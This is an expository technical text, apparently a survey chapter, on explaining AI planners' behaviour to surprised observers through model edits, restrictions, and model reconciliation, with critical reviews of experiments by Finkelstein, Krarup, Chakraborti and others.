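A universal scenario determines the first move, because even the most wasteful plan must have the property. But the smallest change that achieves this may be trivial. The explainer can forbid the taxi to drive towards the station only when it is on its starting square with 6 units of fuel and the passenger waiting. If the only other way out of the square leads towards the passenger, every plan now starts that way. The explanation would then be that the taxi would have gone towards the passenger if it had been forbidden to go towards the station.

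Gigante and colleagues also count changes in a way that makes some natural explanations look large. They change a precondition by adding or removing one complete state at a time. To let the taxi with 6 units of fuel drive straight through, the explainer must allow it to move in each of the three states where its tank is empty. That counts as three changes, and the explanation is about three particular squares. In the method of Finkelstein and colleagues, dropping the fuel precondition is one change, and a person can state it in a few words.

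Changing the starting facts raises a related difficulty. Moving the driver to the depot takes two changes, one to make the old location false and one to make the new location true. Making only the second is a smaller edit, but it leaves the driver in both places at once. Gigante and colleagues therefore let the modeller add conditions that rule out implausible starting states, preconditions and goals. Göbelbecker and colleagues avoid the same error by storing each object's location as a single variable, which can have only one value.

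Gigante and colleagues don't change the effects of actions, for two reasons. An action with changed effects could achieve the goal directly. They also want changes that could realistically happen, and an action that uses no resources may be impossible to build. The second reason matters less when the aim is to explain a surprise, because people can easily forget that driving uses fuel, even though nobody could build a taxi that runs without it.

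Two kinds of scenario and three kinds of change give six problems. For five of them, Gigante and colleagues prove that deciding whether a scenario exists within a given number of changes is PSPACE-complete, like planning itself. For universal scenarios that change preconditions, they prove only a much higher upper bound. These results concern memory more than time. The procedure for starting facts, for example, tries the possible starting states one after another, and there may be exponentially many. Gigante and colleagues leave efficient algorithms to future work, so nobody yet knows how well the method works on realistic tasks.

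### Forcing the observer's alternative on the planner

Krarup and colleagues add the user's suggestion to the model as a constraint. If the user asks why the plan doesn't contain a certain action, the program creates a new fact that records whether the agent has carried out that action, and adds this fact to the goal. The planner then has to include the action. The user sees the old and new plans side by side, with the differences highlighted, and can ask another question about either.

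A model restriction can only remove plans, because every plan for the restricted model is also a plan for the original. It therefore never lowers the optimal cost, whereas dropping preconditions never raises it.

In their warehouse example, two robots, Tom and Jerry, store two pallets on shelves. In the original plan, which takes 20.003 units of time, Jerry moves both pallets. The user asks why Tom doesn't load the second pallet, since he passes it early on. When a constraint requires Tom to load it, the plan takes 23.502 units. The user can compare the plans and see that Tom first drives to the destination shelf to set it up and then goes back for the pallet, because a robot can't set up a shelf while holding a pallet.

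A planner can satisfy the constraint without doing anything useful. When a user asks why Tom doesn't set up shelf 4, the new plan takes 23.004 and has Tom set up the shelf, but nobody uses it and the rest of the work is much the same. Krarup and colleagues therefore wrote a stricter constraint, which requires a chain of actions from the suggested action to one of the goals. Under this constraint, the plan takes 29.003, and Tom puts a pallet on shelf 4 and immediately picks it up again before taking it to its destination. This satisfies the constraint because the delivery now depends on shelf 4, but the detour is still pointless.

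An explainer who edits facts learns something about what the observer may have believed. A restriction doesn't reveal this, because the planner follows the observer's suggestion whatever the reason behind it. But a restriction helps an observer who knows all the facts and has reasoned incorrectly. For example, someone who knew about the taxi's fuel but hadn't calculated whether it was enough could ask why the taxi doesn't pick up the passenger before refuelling. The planner would find no plan that does this, which would correct the mistake.

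An observer who didn't know about fuel would learn only that their suggestion was impossible. Krarup and colleagues don't try to explain why a restricted model has no solution, and refer instead to the work on excuses. The two methods complement each other here, since an excuse for the restricted taxi task would be that the tank holds 6 units and would need to hold 9.

Because people may ask several questions in a row, the planner must also handle several constraints at once. Krarup and colleagues say that a second user study demonstrated the benefits of their approach, and that participants asked five questions on average. In a separate test, a program generated up to 12 questions in a row for each of 30 planning problems. After the fifth question, the planner could still find a plan within five minutes for 27 of the problems.

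In another test, they generated 840 single questions at random. The planner failed to answer 86 of them within the time limit. But on the harder problems, many of the restricted models led to better plans than the original model did. In one problem about stacking crates, forcing the planner to replace an action with a randomly chosen one shortened the plan from about 256 units of time to 171.

A restriction can't lower the optimal cost, so the original plan can't have been optimal. The planner had stopped at the best plan it could find in the time available, and the constraint happened to lead it to a better one. A user who had suggested that action would have been right. An explainer who assumes the agent behaves optimally, and looks only for facts the observer has missed, would not discover that the plan was suboptimal.

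## Searching for the smallest set of edits that works

An observer may have missed more than one fact, and it is rarely clear in advance which edits will work, so an explainer has to search combinations of them. If several combinations reproduce the expected behaviour, it should report the one that changes the model least. Finkelstein and colleagues do this with a search based on Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest path through a network.

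### Trying the smallest changes first

Each edited model is a node in the network, and the search starts from the original model. A link applies one more edit, and its length is the distance between the model before the edit and the model after it. The explainer keeps a list of nodes that it has reached but not tested, which at first contains only the original model. It then repeats four steps:

1. Take the node whose links from the original model have the smallest total length.
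2. Recompute the actor's policy in that model, usually by training the actor there.
3. If the policy agrees with the observer's expectation in every state the expectation covers, stop and report the edits.
4. Otherwise, add to the list every model that one further edit would produce.

If the list runs out, no combination of the available edits explains the behaviour.

In the earlier example, the observer expected the taxi with 6 units of fuel to finish the job at a cost of 9, as if neither the wall nor the fuel mattered. The explainer can remove the wall, drop the fuel precondition or ignore fuel consumption, and each edit counts as a distance of 1.

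| Step | Edits applied | Lowest cost | Expected plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 16 | no |
| 2 | wall removed | 14 | no |
| 3 | fuel precondition dropped | 11 | no |
| 4 | fuel consumption ignored | 11 | no |
| 5 | wall removed, fuel precondition dropped | 9 | yes |

The search stops at the fifth model, so it never tests the combination of removing the wall and ignoring fuel consumption, which also leads to the expected plan and is just as small a change. The explainer gives the observer one pair rather than the other only because of the order in which it listed the edits. To find every smallest explanation, it would have to test the remaining pairs before stopping.

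### When the first success is the smallest

Finkelstein and colleagues guarantee the smallest explanation if the distance between models is additive and monotonic. Additive means the distance from the original model to an edited one equals the sum of the distances along the links between them. Monotonic means a further edit never brings the model closer to the original.

No passing node is closer to the original than the first one the explainer finds, because the explainer always tests the nearest node on its list. When a node passes, the explainer has already tested and rejected everything nearer. Every other node on the list is at least as far from the original, and adding edits to those nodes can't bring them closer.

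This argument holds only if the explainer tests each model when removing it from the list, rather than when adding it. Suppose a single edit of size 3 works, and so do two edits of size 1 together. An explainer that tested models when adding them would find the large edit first and report it, although the two small edits change the model less.

A count of edits is both additive and monotonic, but a distance that compares numbers may be neither. Suppose a robot takes a road that costs 9, and the observer expected it to take a path that costs 9.5. One available edit raises the road's cost by 3, another lowers it by 2, and the distance between two models is the difference in the road's cost. The explainer first tries lowering the cost, which fails, then raises it by 3, gets the expected behaviour and stops. Applying both edits would also have made the path the better choice, while raising the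 road's cost by only 1. The search would have reached that model later, because it adds the lengths of the two edits, 3 and 2, and so places the model at 5.

The guarantee also assumes that the explainer can work out what the actor would do. If the actor fails to learn a good policy in one of the edited models, the explainer may reject a set of edits that works and report a larger one. Training usually involves chance, so two runs of the same search can produce different explanations.

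#### When the order of the edits matters

Removing a wall and then dropping the fuel precondition gives the same model as making the two edits in the reverse order. If order doesn't matter for any of the edits on the list, the explainer can record which sets it has tested and skip other orderings of the same set.

The order of edits matters for the two main determinizations. The delivery robot can take the road, the bridge or the unreliable lift. If the explainer first keeps only the most likely outcome of every action, the lift never works. The all-outcomes edit then changes nothing, because each action has only one outcome left, and the robot takes the bridge. If the explainer applies the all-outcomes edit first, the robot can choose to have the lift work. The most-likely-outcome edit then has nothing to remove, and the robot takes the lift. An explainer that tested only one order could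 miss the behaviour the observer expected.

### How many models the actor has to learn

With 20 edits and a limit of $k$ edits at a time, the number of models to test is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{20}{i} \quad \text{if order is irrelevant, and} \quad \sum_{i=0}^{k} \frac{20!}{(20-i)!} \quad \text{if it matters,}$$

counting the original model and using no edit twice.

| Limit on edits | Sets, if order is irrelevant | Sequences, if order matters |
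|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 21 |
| 2 | 211 | 401 |
| 3 | 1,351 | 7,241 |
| 4 | 6,196 | 123,521 |

Testing this many sets could take a long time because each model may require a complete training run. Finkelstein and colleagues trained their actors for between 600,000 and 1,000,000 episodes in each environment. An episode is one attempt at the task and lasts at most 60 steps. At 600,000 episodes per model, testing all 1,351 sets would take about 811 million episodes.

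If a single edit is enough, the search ends after testing at most 21 models, or about 13 million episodes. It takes longest when no combination of edits up to the limit works, because the explainer has to test them all.

### Reusing what the actor has learned

Most edits leave most of the environment unchanged, so training from scratch after each one repeats a lot of work. Finkelstein and colleagues therefore start each new training run from the policy the actor learned in an earlier model. An actor that has learned to pick up passengers and refuel doesn't have to relearn these skills when an edit removes a wall.

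But starting from an old policy can make an actor slow to learn what has changed. A taxi that already has a good route may rarely drive to where the wall used to be. The explainer therefore collects new experience first in the states that the edit affects directly, then in the states around them.

For example, suppose a square next to the wall was 6 moves from the goal by the old route, and the square on the other side of the wall is 2 moves from the goal. Removing the wall cuts the first square's distance to 3. The next square along the old route drops from 5 moves to 4, because the taxi can turn back and go through the gap. The square after that stays at 4, since turning back would take 5. The update can stop there in that direction, without revisiting the rest of the town.

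This requires an environment where the explainer can place the actor in any state, as most simulations allow. It also works best when the actor keeps a separate value for each state. If the actor stores its values in a neural network, learning about the squares near the wall may also change its estimates for distant squares.

### Testing edits in groups

The actor may have to train for a long time only to show that an edit makes no difference. Finkelstein and colleagues reduce this work by applying a group of similar edits at once. If the taxi doesn't change its behaviour when it can drive through every wall, the explainer doesn't test removing each wall separately.

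Suppose a group contains $n$ edits and has a probability $q$ of leaving the behaviour unchanged. The explainer always pays for one group test, and pays for the $n$ separate tests only if the group makes a difference. The expected number of training runs is

$$1 + (1-q)\,n$$

which is less than $n$ when $q$ is greater than $1/n$. With five edits in a group, the test is worthwhile if the group makes no difference more than one time in five.

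The explainer saves many more training runs once it starts combining edits. Suppose it divides 20 edits into four groups of five, and three of the groups make no difference. If it discards those 15 edits for good, it has to test only the original model, the four groups, the five remaining edits, their 10 pairs and their 10 triples, which takes 30 training runs instead of 1,351.

#### The origin of group tests in environment redesign

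Finkelstein and colleagues borrowed both the search and the group tests from research on redesigning environments. In *Equi-Reward Utility Maximizing Design in Stochastic Environments* (2017), Keren, Pineda and colleagues asked how a designer with a limited budget should change an environment so that an agent does as well as possible in it. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner has to collect the dirt in a living room. The designer can move furniture out of the way or lay high-friction tiles where the robot tends to slip, but can make only a few changes.

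Their search also starts from the original environment and adds one change at a time. It chooses what to try next by estimating how well the agent could do after further changes, rather than by trying the smallest changes first. If these estimates are never too low, the search always finds the best design.

Keren, Pineda and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Heuristic Search for Optimal Environment Redesign*, obtained such estimates from groups of changes. For example, to estimate the benefit of removing one chair, the program removes all the furniture in that part of the room and computes how well the robot would do. It reuses the result for every other piece of furniture there. The estimate is never too low as long as no change can make the agent worse off and the order of the changes doesn't matter. They prove that both conditions hold if every change only makes more actions available.

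They tested this on six kinds of problem with a limit of 20 minutes per problem. When the designer could make three changes to the living room, an exhaustive search took about 230 seconds on average, while the search with stored group estimates took about 6. These averages cover only the problems solved by every method that solved at least one. With four changes to a block-stacking problem, the fastest version examined about 1,900 sets of changes on average, compared with about 795,000 for a method that turned the whole redesign into a single planning problem. But on Box World, a delivery problem, group estimates made the search slightly slower than exhaustive search when only one change was allowed.

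### How a group test can discard the right explanation

Suppose an actor can take route A, which costs 6, or route B, which costs 7. It takes A, but the observer expected B. Each route has a wall. Removing the wall on B lowers the cost of B to 5, and removing the wall on A lowers the cost of A to 4.

| Walls removed | Cost of A | Cost of B | Actor takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | 7 | A |
| wall on B | 6 | 5 | B |
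| wall on A | 4 | 7 | A |
| both | 4 | 5 | A |

Removing the wall on B explains the surprise, because the observer may not have known about that wall. But an explainer that tests removing both walls together finds that the actor still takes route A, so it discards both edits. If no other edit on its list works, it reports that it has no explanation, although removing the wall on B alone would have been enough. If another edit works, such as closing route A for roadworks, it gives the observer that explanation instead.

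The same group test would give a safe estimate in redesign, because removing both walls is at least as good for the agent as removing either one alone. The lowest cost is 5 with the wall on B removed, and 4 with the wall on A or both walls removed. A designer who could remove only one wall would choose the one on A, because that helps the agent more, whereas the explanation requires removing the one on B.

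Keren and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that their estimates are unreliable when the designer wants an agent to adopt a particular policy, a problem known as policy teaching. An explainer also looks for a change that leads to a particular policy, so it can't rely on the original method's guarantee. They gave a similar warning in 2017 about estimates from simplified environments, because simplification can change which policies are optimal. Finkelstein and colleagues acknowledge that testing edits in groups compromises optimality.

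Testing edits in groups can also miss edits that work only when combined with edits from another group. Suppose a wall blocks a short path and there is a locked gate behind it. Removing every wall leaves the gate locked, and unlocking every gate leaves the wall in place, so neither group of edits makes a difference alone. An explainer that discards both groups will never test removing the wall and unlocking the gate together.

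In their experiments, Finkelstein and colleagues used an even stricter rule, which discards the edits in a group if the group leaves the satisfaction ratio unchanged, even though the actor's behaviour may have changed. Suppose the expectation covers two states and the actor originally matches it in only one. If a group of edits corrects the mismatch but breaks the existing match, the ratio stays at 1/2. The explainer then discards the edit that corrected the mismatch, even if that edit alone would have produced a full match.

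An explainer could avoid the error with routes A and B by first testing all 20 edits separately, then using groups only to narrow down the pairs and triples. This would take 20 training runs, still a small fraction of 1,351, but it would not help with the wall and the gate.

### The 2022 experiments

Finkelstein and colleagues tried the method in 12 environments. They used three grid worlds with a single agent:

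- Frozen Lake, where the agent may slip and end the attempt.
- Taxi, with the fuel tank and filling station.
- Apple-Picking, a version of Taxi in which the agent collects apples and may have to stop when it runs into a thorny wall.

Seven more came from PDDLGym, a collection of planning problems adapted for learning agents: Sokoban, Blocks World, Towers of Hanoi, Snake, Rearrangement, Triangle Tireworld and Exploding Blocks. These seven have written models, which the explainer could edit but the actor had no access to. The last two environments had multiple agents. In one, two agents pushed boxes in Sokoban, and in the other, several taxis could collide.

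The single agents learned with Q-learning, SARSA, CEM or DQN, which uses a neural network to estimate how good each action is. The teams used PPO. The observers were simulated, and each lacked some facts about the environment.

The explainer had five types of edit: merging states, keeping an action's likely outcome, making all its outcomes available, dropping preconditions and ignoring deletions. For each environment, a program generated every edit that applied, each affecting one action or one variable. The explainer could combine up to three. The researchers compared three versions of the search.

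| Search | How the actor learns in an edited model | Group tests |
|---|---|---|
| BASE | from scratch | no |
| PRE-TRAIN | from an earlier policy, updating first where the edit acts | no |
| PRE+CLUSTER | as in PRE-TRAIN | yes |

With DQN, BASE had the highest satisfaction ratio but was much slower than PRE+CLUSTER, the fastest of the three methods. In Triangle Tireworld, BASE took more than seven times as long. PRE+CLUSTER's lowest satisfaction ratio in any environment was 84%. With several agents, PRE+CLUSTER was again the fastest in both environments, and its satisfaction ratio was up to 10% lower. Finkelstein and colleagues report in the paper's supplement that it was also the fastest with SARSA, CEM and Q-learning.

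The 84% is hard to interpret because the paper defines the ratio in two ways. If it is an average share of covered states, the search may have found a full explanation in far fewer than 84% of the test cases. The comparison shows the combined effect of adding group tests. It can't separate the speed gained by reusing policies from the speed gained by updating them first where the edit acts, because PRE-TRAIN does both.

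The researchers hid certain facts from each simulated observer, so they could have checked whether the explanation named those facts, but neither the paper nor its supplement reports how often it did. The satisfaction ratio doesn't measure this. It would be 1 for any set of edits that produced the expected behaviour, even by accident, and a long list of combinations makes such accidents more likely. For example, if the observer didn't know about a wall, an explanation that changed the fuel tank instead would still get a ratio of 1 if it produced the expected behaviour.

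The right explanation may take a different form from the missing fact. For example, if the model lists the taxi's four directions as separate actions, a search limited to three edits can't drop the fuel precondition from all four, but one edit that merges the fuel levels might produce the same behaviour. A fair check would count that edit as finding the missing fact.

Finkelstein and colleagues also don't report the number of edits in the explanations. BASE is designed to find the smallest explanation and group tests may lead to a larger one, so this number would have shown how much larger, if at all, the faster searches' explanations were. They also don't report how often a randomly chosen set of edits would have matched the same expectations. Without that figure, a high ratio could mean that the search is good at finding explanations, or that the simulated observers' expectations were easy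 to satisfy.

The method in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* avoids this kind of search. It trains a model to predict how the state of the world should have differed, so it doesn't have to retrain the agent for each possible change. This works better for an observer who was wrong about the situation, such as how much fuel the taxi had, than for one who was wrong about the rules.

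## Using a known model of the observer: model reconciliation

A search over transforms starts from the observer's expectation because the explainer doesn't know what the observer believes. An explainer that has a model of those beliefs can compare it with the agent's model and look for the differences that caused the surprise. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) takes this approach. It defines an explanation as a set of corrections to the observer's model that makes the agent's plan look better in that model, and ideally optimal.

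### The formal problem

The problem consists of a plan and two models:

$$\langle \pi^*, \langle M, M_O \rangle \rangle$$

$M$ is the agent's model, $M_O$ is the explainer's estimate of the observer's model, and $\pi^*$ is a plan that is optimal in $M$. Both models are deterministic. The explainer splits each model into single statements, such as "the robot starts in room 1" or "driving requires a tucked arm", which cover the starting facts, the goal, and the preconditions, effects and cost of every action.

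A correction adds one statement to the observer's model or removes one. It may add only statements that the agent's model $M$ contains and remove only statements that $M$ lacks, so every correction brings the observer's model closer to $M$. Chakraborti and colleagues note that without this rule a planner could give explanations that are false according to $M$.

Let $c_{M}(\pi)$ be the cost of plan $\pi$ in model $M$, and let it be infinite if the plan fails there. A set of corrections that turns $M_O$ into $\hat{M}$ is an explanation if it brings the plan closer to the optimum:

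$$c_{\hat{M}}(\pi^*) - C^*(\hat{M}) < c_{M_O}(\pi^*) - C^*(M_O)$$

The explanation is complete if the left side is zero, which means that the plan is optimal in the corrected model.

The paper's example is the Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm. To take a block to another location, it picks up the block, tucks in its arm, drives and puts the block down. The observer doesn't know that the robot may topple over if it drives with its arm out, so they expect a three-action plan without the tucking. The explanation is that driving requires a tucked arm, a precondition missing from the observer's model. Once the observer knows this, the three-action plan no longer works and the robot's four-action plan is the shortest.

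### Four kinds of explanation

The observer in this example is wrong about more than the arm. Driving also requires the robot to crouch, and tucking the arm makes it crouch automatically. To see how the kinds of explanation differ, suppose the observer makes one further mistake. The robot can throw soft objects to the other location, but the observer thinks it can throw the block too, and so expects a plan of only two actions. The observer is missing four facts:

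1. Driving requires a tucked arm.
2. Driving requires a crouch.
3. Tucking the arm also makes the robot crouch.
4. Throwing requires a soft object.

A model patch explanation lists every difference between the two models. A plan patch explanation lists only the differences that concern actions in the agent's plan. A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of corrections that makes the plan optimal in the observer's model. A minimally monotonic explanation is the smallest set that also keeps the plan optimal no matter which remaining differences the observer learns about later.

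| Explanation | Facts given | Is the plan now optimal? | After later corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model patch | 1, 2, 3, 4 | yes | nothing left to correct |
| Plan patch | 1, 2, 3 | no, throwing looks cheaper | optimal once the observer learns fact 4 |
| Minimally complete | 1, 4 | yes | fails if the observer learns only fact 2 |
| Minimally monotonic | 2, 3, 4 | yes | stays optimal |

The minimally complete explanation fails because an observer who knows facts 1, 2 and 4 thinks the robot has to tuck its arm and crouch separately. The robot's plan contains no separate crouch, so the plan now looks impossible. This can also happen when an observer asks about several plans in a row, since explaining one plan may undermine the explanation of an earlier one.

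Facts 1, 3 and 4 would also be a minimally monotonic explanation, and arguably a better one. An observer who knows only facts 2, 3 and 4 thinks the robot could equally well have crouched without tucking its arm. The robot's plan is still optimal, because the definition allows ties, but the observer may well ask why the robot tucked its arm.

### Searching through the models in between

To find a minimally complete explanation, the explainer starts from the observer's model and tries single corrections, then pairs, and so on, each time checking whether the agent's plan is optimal in the corrected model. It first tries corrections to actions in the agent's plan or in the plan the observer currently expects, since other corrections can't change which of the two costs less.

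To find a minimally monotonic explanation, the explainer starts from the agent's model and searches for the largest set of facts it can safely leave out. If leaving out some facts makes the plan look wrong, the explainer needn't try leaving out those facts together with others. With the Fetch, the explainer can leave out fact 1 or fact 2, but not both, and it must include facts 3 and 4.

Chakraborti and colleagues tested both searches on standard planning problems after deleting random preconditions and effects from the observer's model. On four block-stacking problems with 10 differences, the minimally complete explanations had 2 or 3 corrections and took 12 to 127 seconds to find. The minimally monotonic ones had 3 to 5 corrections and took 5 to 18 minutes, although the search examined at most 128 of the 1,024 possible models. On delivery problems with 5 differences, even the minimally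 complete explanations needed 4 or 5 corrections.

Search time rises steeply with the number of differences between the agent's and observer's models. On one block-stacking problem, the search for a minimally complete explanation took 18 seconds with 3 differences and almost two hours with 10.

Much of this time goes into checking whether the plan is optimal, so Chakraborti and colleagues also tried three easier checks instead. First, the agent's plan must work in the corrected model. Second, either its cost must have fallen or the plan the observer expected must no longer work. Third, every action in the agent's plan must produce something that a later action or the goal needs. On two delivery problems, this version gave 3 corrections where the exact search gave 5. Since 5 was the smallest number that made the plan optimal, the shorter explanations can't have made it optimal.

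### How reconciliation differs from a search over transforms

Model reconciliation adds true facts to the observer's model until the agent's actual plan looks right. A search over transforms instead edits the agent's model until the behaviour the observer expected would be right. The search needs only that expectation and a list of edits, while reconciliation needs an estimate of everything relevant that the observer believes.

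The methods agree most easily when the observer plans well and has missed only one fact. Adding that fact to the observer's model gives the agent's model, where the actual plan is optimal, and removing it from the agent's model gives the observer's model, where the expected plan is optimal. A search over transforms may still return a different edit that produces the same behaviour. For the taxi, dropping the fuel precondition and ignoring fuel consumption led to the same route, but an explainer with the observer's model could see which of the two facts the observer had missed.

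If the observer doesn't know two facts, the methods can give explanations of different lengths. Suppose a robot takes a western corridor at a cost of 10. The observer expected it to go east at a cost of 6, not knowing that the way east was blocked.

| What the observer doesn't know | Search over transforms | Reconciliation |
|---|---|---|
| The only eastern corridor has rubble in it and then a locked door | remove both obstacles | mention either one |
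| There are two eastern corridors, each blocked by rubble | clear either one | mention both |

If there is only one eastern corridor, either obstacle is enough to show that the robot can't use it, but both must be removed before it can. An observer told only about the rubble will be surprised again if someone clears it and the robot still goes west.

If both eastern corridors are blocked, clearing one in the model is enough to send the robot east. But an observer who is told only about that blockage will expect the robot to use the other corridor. The transform search has reproduced the expected behaviour without finding enough information to correct the observer's expectation. Reconciliation avoids this because it checks the agent's plan against every alternative in the corrected model.

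Reconciliation also has to account for the whole plan, even if only the first move surprised the observer. Suppose the observer doesn't know about the wall or the taxi's need for fuel, and expected the taxi to start towards the passenger. Dropping the fuel precondition from the agent's model produces the expected first move. But adding that precondition to the observer's model isn't enough, because the taxi's detour round the wall still looks two actions too long, so a complete explanation has to mention the wall as well.

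### What people made of the explanations

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and two colleagues tested the approach on people in 2018, in a study also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. They used a mock search-and-rescue mission in a damaged building. The robot inside had an accurate model of which paths rubble had blocked or opened, while a person outside had an inaccurate map, so the two models differed only in their starting facts.

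In the first experiment, participants played the robot and explained 12 plans by marking changes on the other person's map. Twelve participants had to show that each plan was correct and optimal, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. Another ten also had to use as little information as possible, and they mostly produced minimally complete explanations. The researchers suggest that the first group's full lists were short enough for brevity not to matter.

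Participants agreed more readily that map changes were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many added written comments, and some compared the cost of the plan with the cost of particular alternatives. Others left out facts that the person receiving the explanation could work out by watching the robot. For example, someone whose map shows a corridor as blocked can tell that the corridor is clear when the robot drives through it.

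In the second experiment, 27 participants played the person outside and judged whether the robot's plans were optimal or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. The 2018 study reports that the great majority of those who asked for an explanation judged the plan correctly.

After a model patch or minimally complete explanation, the correct answer was always "optimal", so a participant who just trusted the robot would have done well. The plan patch explanations were a better test, because on some maps they showed only that the plan would work. Participants usually drew the right conclusion on those maps too. But the results cover only people who had asked for an explanation, so they don't show how much the explanations improved anyone's judgement. The participants were also few, young and mostly male, and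 none of them had to understand a new rule about what the robot could do.

The experiment also included robots that gave up some efficiency to meet people's expectations. The robot's optimal plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections to explain. Plans that looked optimal on the participant's map needed no corrections but had a cost of 16. A compromise between the two had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction.

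### When nobody knows the observer's model

The 2017 paper assumes the explainer has the observer's model, in the same planning language as the agent's, but acknowledges that in practice the explainer would have to learn it. A wrong estimate of that model can make the explanation inadequate. If the explainer wrongly assumes the observer knows the Fetch can't throw blocks, it will mention only the tucked arm, leaving the observer wondering why the robot didn't throw the block. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) has a chapter on acquiring models of the observer, which also covers handling uncertainty about them and explaining plans without one.

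Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, object that it is unrealistic to expect users of an assistive robot to fully describe their beliefs. Their robot, a wheelchair-mounted arm for people with severe motor impairments, instead infers the relevant belief from the user's question. For example, someone who asks why the robot can't grasp the greenish cup presumably thinks it knows about such a cup and can see it.

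A language model compares the question with the robot's records. It checks, in order, whether the records include this type of object, whether the action is in fact available, whether the robot has located the object, and whether an unmet precondition blocks the action. It stops at the first answer that accounts for the question. If none does, the robot says that it hasn't been trained to do what the user asked.

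The method also allows for the robot being wrong. In the 2017 formulation, corrections only move the observer's model towards the agent's, so a mistaken robot would pass on its mistake. With this method, if the robot says it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that it is closed, and the robot changes its own model.

Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 situations, running each three times. It correctly explained every failure to locate an object and 78.8% of the cases with an unmet precondition. Of its suggestions for recovering from a failure, 78.1% were correct. Some errors came from obscure names in the robot's records. For example, a kitchen cabinet was listed under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes misinterpreted as an IKEA bag. Adding a dictionary of such names raised the share of unmet preconditions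 explained correctly to 92.4%.

That test used only 11 situations, and the scores average the judgements of one researcher and the language model that produced the answers. No users have evaluated the explanations yet. The robot schedules one action at a time, so it only has to explain why an action isn't possible. Explaining why a long plan is better than the alternatives would require knowing more about what the user believes, and Besch and colleagues leave that to future work.

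*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* still assumes that both models are known, but applies reconciliation to harder environments: hybrid systems, which combine discrete steps with quantities that change continuously, such as the charge in a battery. The thesis considers tasks that the observer wrongly thinks have a solution.

In its main example, a warehouse robot has to carry a box to another part of the building. The observer doesn't know about some obstacles, or about oil on the floor that makes the robot use 4 units of charge per cell instead of 2. The program takes a route the observer believes would work and checks it in the agent's model. If an obstacle blocks the route, the program reports the obstacle. If the battery would run out, it finds a minimal set of constraints that can't all hold and reports the stretch of the route they belong to, such as the oily cells. It then checks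 the next route this explanation hasn't ruled out, until none are left.

Processing one route took 0.2 seconds on average, but the number of routes grows very quickly with the permitted length. In one warehouse problem, raising the limit from 10 steps to 15 increased the number of routes from 64 to 98,862. The larger search took more than three and a half hours and found 41,513 stretches where the battery would fail. An explainer can therefore answer a question about a particular route quickly, but showing that no route works may take hours and produce an explanation too long to be of much use to a person.

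### Observers who don't plan optimally

A complete explanation makes the plan optimal in the corrected model, but the observer still has to recognise this. The 2017 paper assumes that the observer can plan as well as the agent. In the 2018 study, participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the plan was already optimal on their own map. The researchers attribute this partly to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and partly to the effort of planning. The exact rate is uncertain because the analysis refers to 382 cases that required explanations, but 27 people with 12 maps each could have produced only 324 cases in total.

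Chakraborti and colleagues suggest accounting for observers who are weaker planners by assuming that they accept near-optimal plans or consider only a few of the best plans. This could also shorten explanations, since the explainer would have to rule out only the alternatives the observer might think of.

Model reconciliation wouldn't help an observer who has all the facts but hasn't worked out what follows from them, because their model already matches the agent's and there is nothing to correct. Model restrictions are more useful in that case. The participants who added cost comparisons to their map changes were supplying reasoning as well as facts.

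### The order of the corrections

In the formal problem, an explanation is an unordered set of corrections. But people usually hear corrections one at a time and may revise their expectations after each. *Order Matters* (Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of someone planning a shopping trip whose friend says that the car is ready, then that the rain will stop, and only then that the shops are closed.

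The Fetch example shows how much difference the order can make. Suppose the observer already knows that the robot can't throw the block. If they first hear that driving requires a tucked arm, they expect the robot to tuck its arm and drive. Hearing next that tucking makes the robot crouch, and then that driving requires a crouch, doesn't change that plan. If they instead hear about the crouch requirement first, then the tucked arm, and finally that tucking makes the robot crouch, the plan they expect changes three times, first to crouching and driving, then to tucking, crouching and driving, and finally to tucking and driving.

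Zakershahrak and colleagues asked people to explain a situation one fact at a time, then trained a program on the orders they chose to learn what makes an order easy to follow. The program scored each step with a weighted sum of several features and adjusted the weights to fit people's choices. It gave high weights to measures of how much the listener's best plan would change. In a task about guiding someone out of a damaged office building, the learned order matched 23 of 27 responses that the program hadn't trained on.

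In a second task, participants received warnings about dangerous places in a maze and had to find the right route. With the learned order, 26 of 27 succeeded, compared with 41 of 48 with a random order and 8 of 12 when the warnings were sorted by distance from the start. Participants also reported the lowest workload with the learned order, with a weighted score of 41.9 compared with 52.5 and 58.4 for the other two orders.

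The workload difference was statistically significant, but the evidence for better accuracy is weaker. If the learned and random orders were equally good, chance would give the learned order at least this large an advantage about 14% of the time. Zakershahrak and colleagues also used only 87 of the 163 responses. They excluded anyone who took more than four minutes, which may have removed some of the people who found the order they were given hardest to follow.

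Choosing an order this way makes the explainer depend even more on its model of the observer, because it has to predict what the observer will expect after every fact, not just after the last one. If the observer doesn't plan optimally, each of these predictions may be wrong.

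## Working from a simulator or a trained agent when no editable model exists

Model reconciliation compares two written models, and a search over transforms edits one, but many agents have no written model. A video game takes a button press and returns the next screen, and a robot may rely on a neural network whose millions of numbers nobody can read as rules. An explainer can still run such a program, often from any situation they choose, which is enough to recover individual rules and to see how the agent's behaviour changes with its surroundings.

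### Recovering a missing precondition

Sreedharan and colleagues need only a simulator that takes a state and an action and either returns the next state and the cost or reports that the action failed. The observer supplies a list of concepts that seem relevant to the task, such as "the tank has fuel". For each concept, a trained classifier determines whether it holds in a given state. The observer then proposes a foil. If one of its actions fails, the explainer looks for the missing precondition in three steps:

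1. List the concepts that are absent in the state where the action failed.
2. Sample other states by taking short random walks from the states in the agent's plan and in the foil.
3. Whenever the action succeeds in a sampled state, strike out every listed concept that is absent there.

An action succeeds only when all its preconditions hold, so if it succeeds while a concept is absent, that concept isn't a precondition. The explainer ignores samples in which the action fails, because a different precondition may have been missing.

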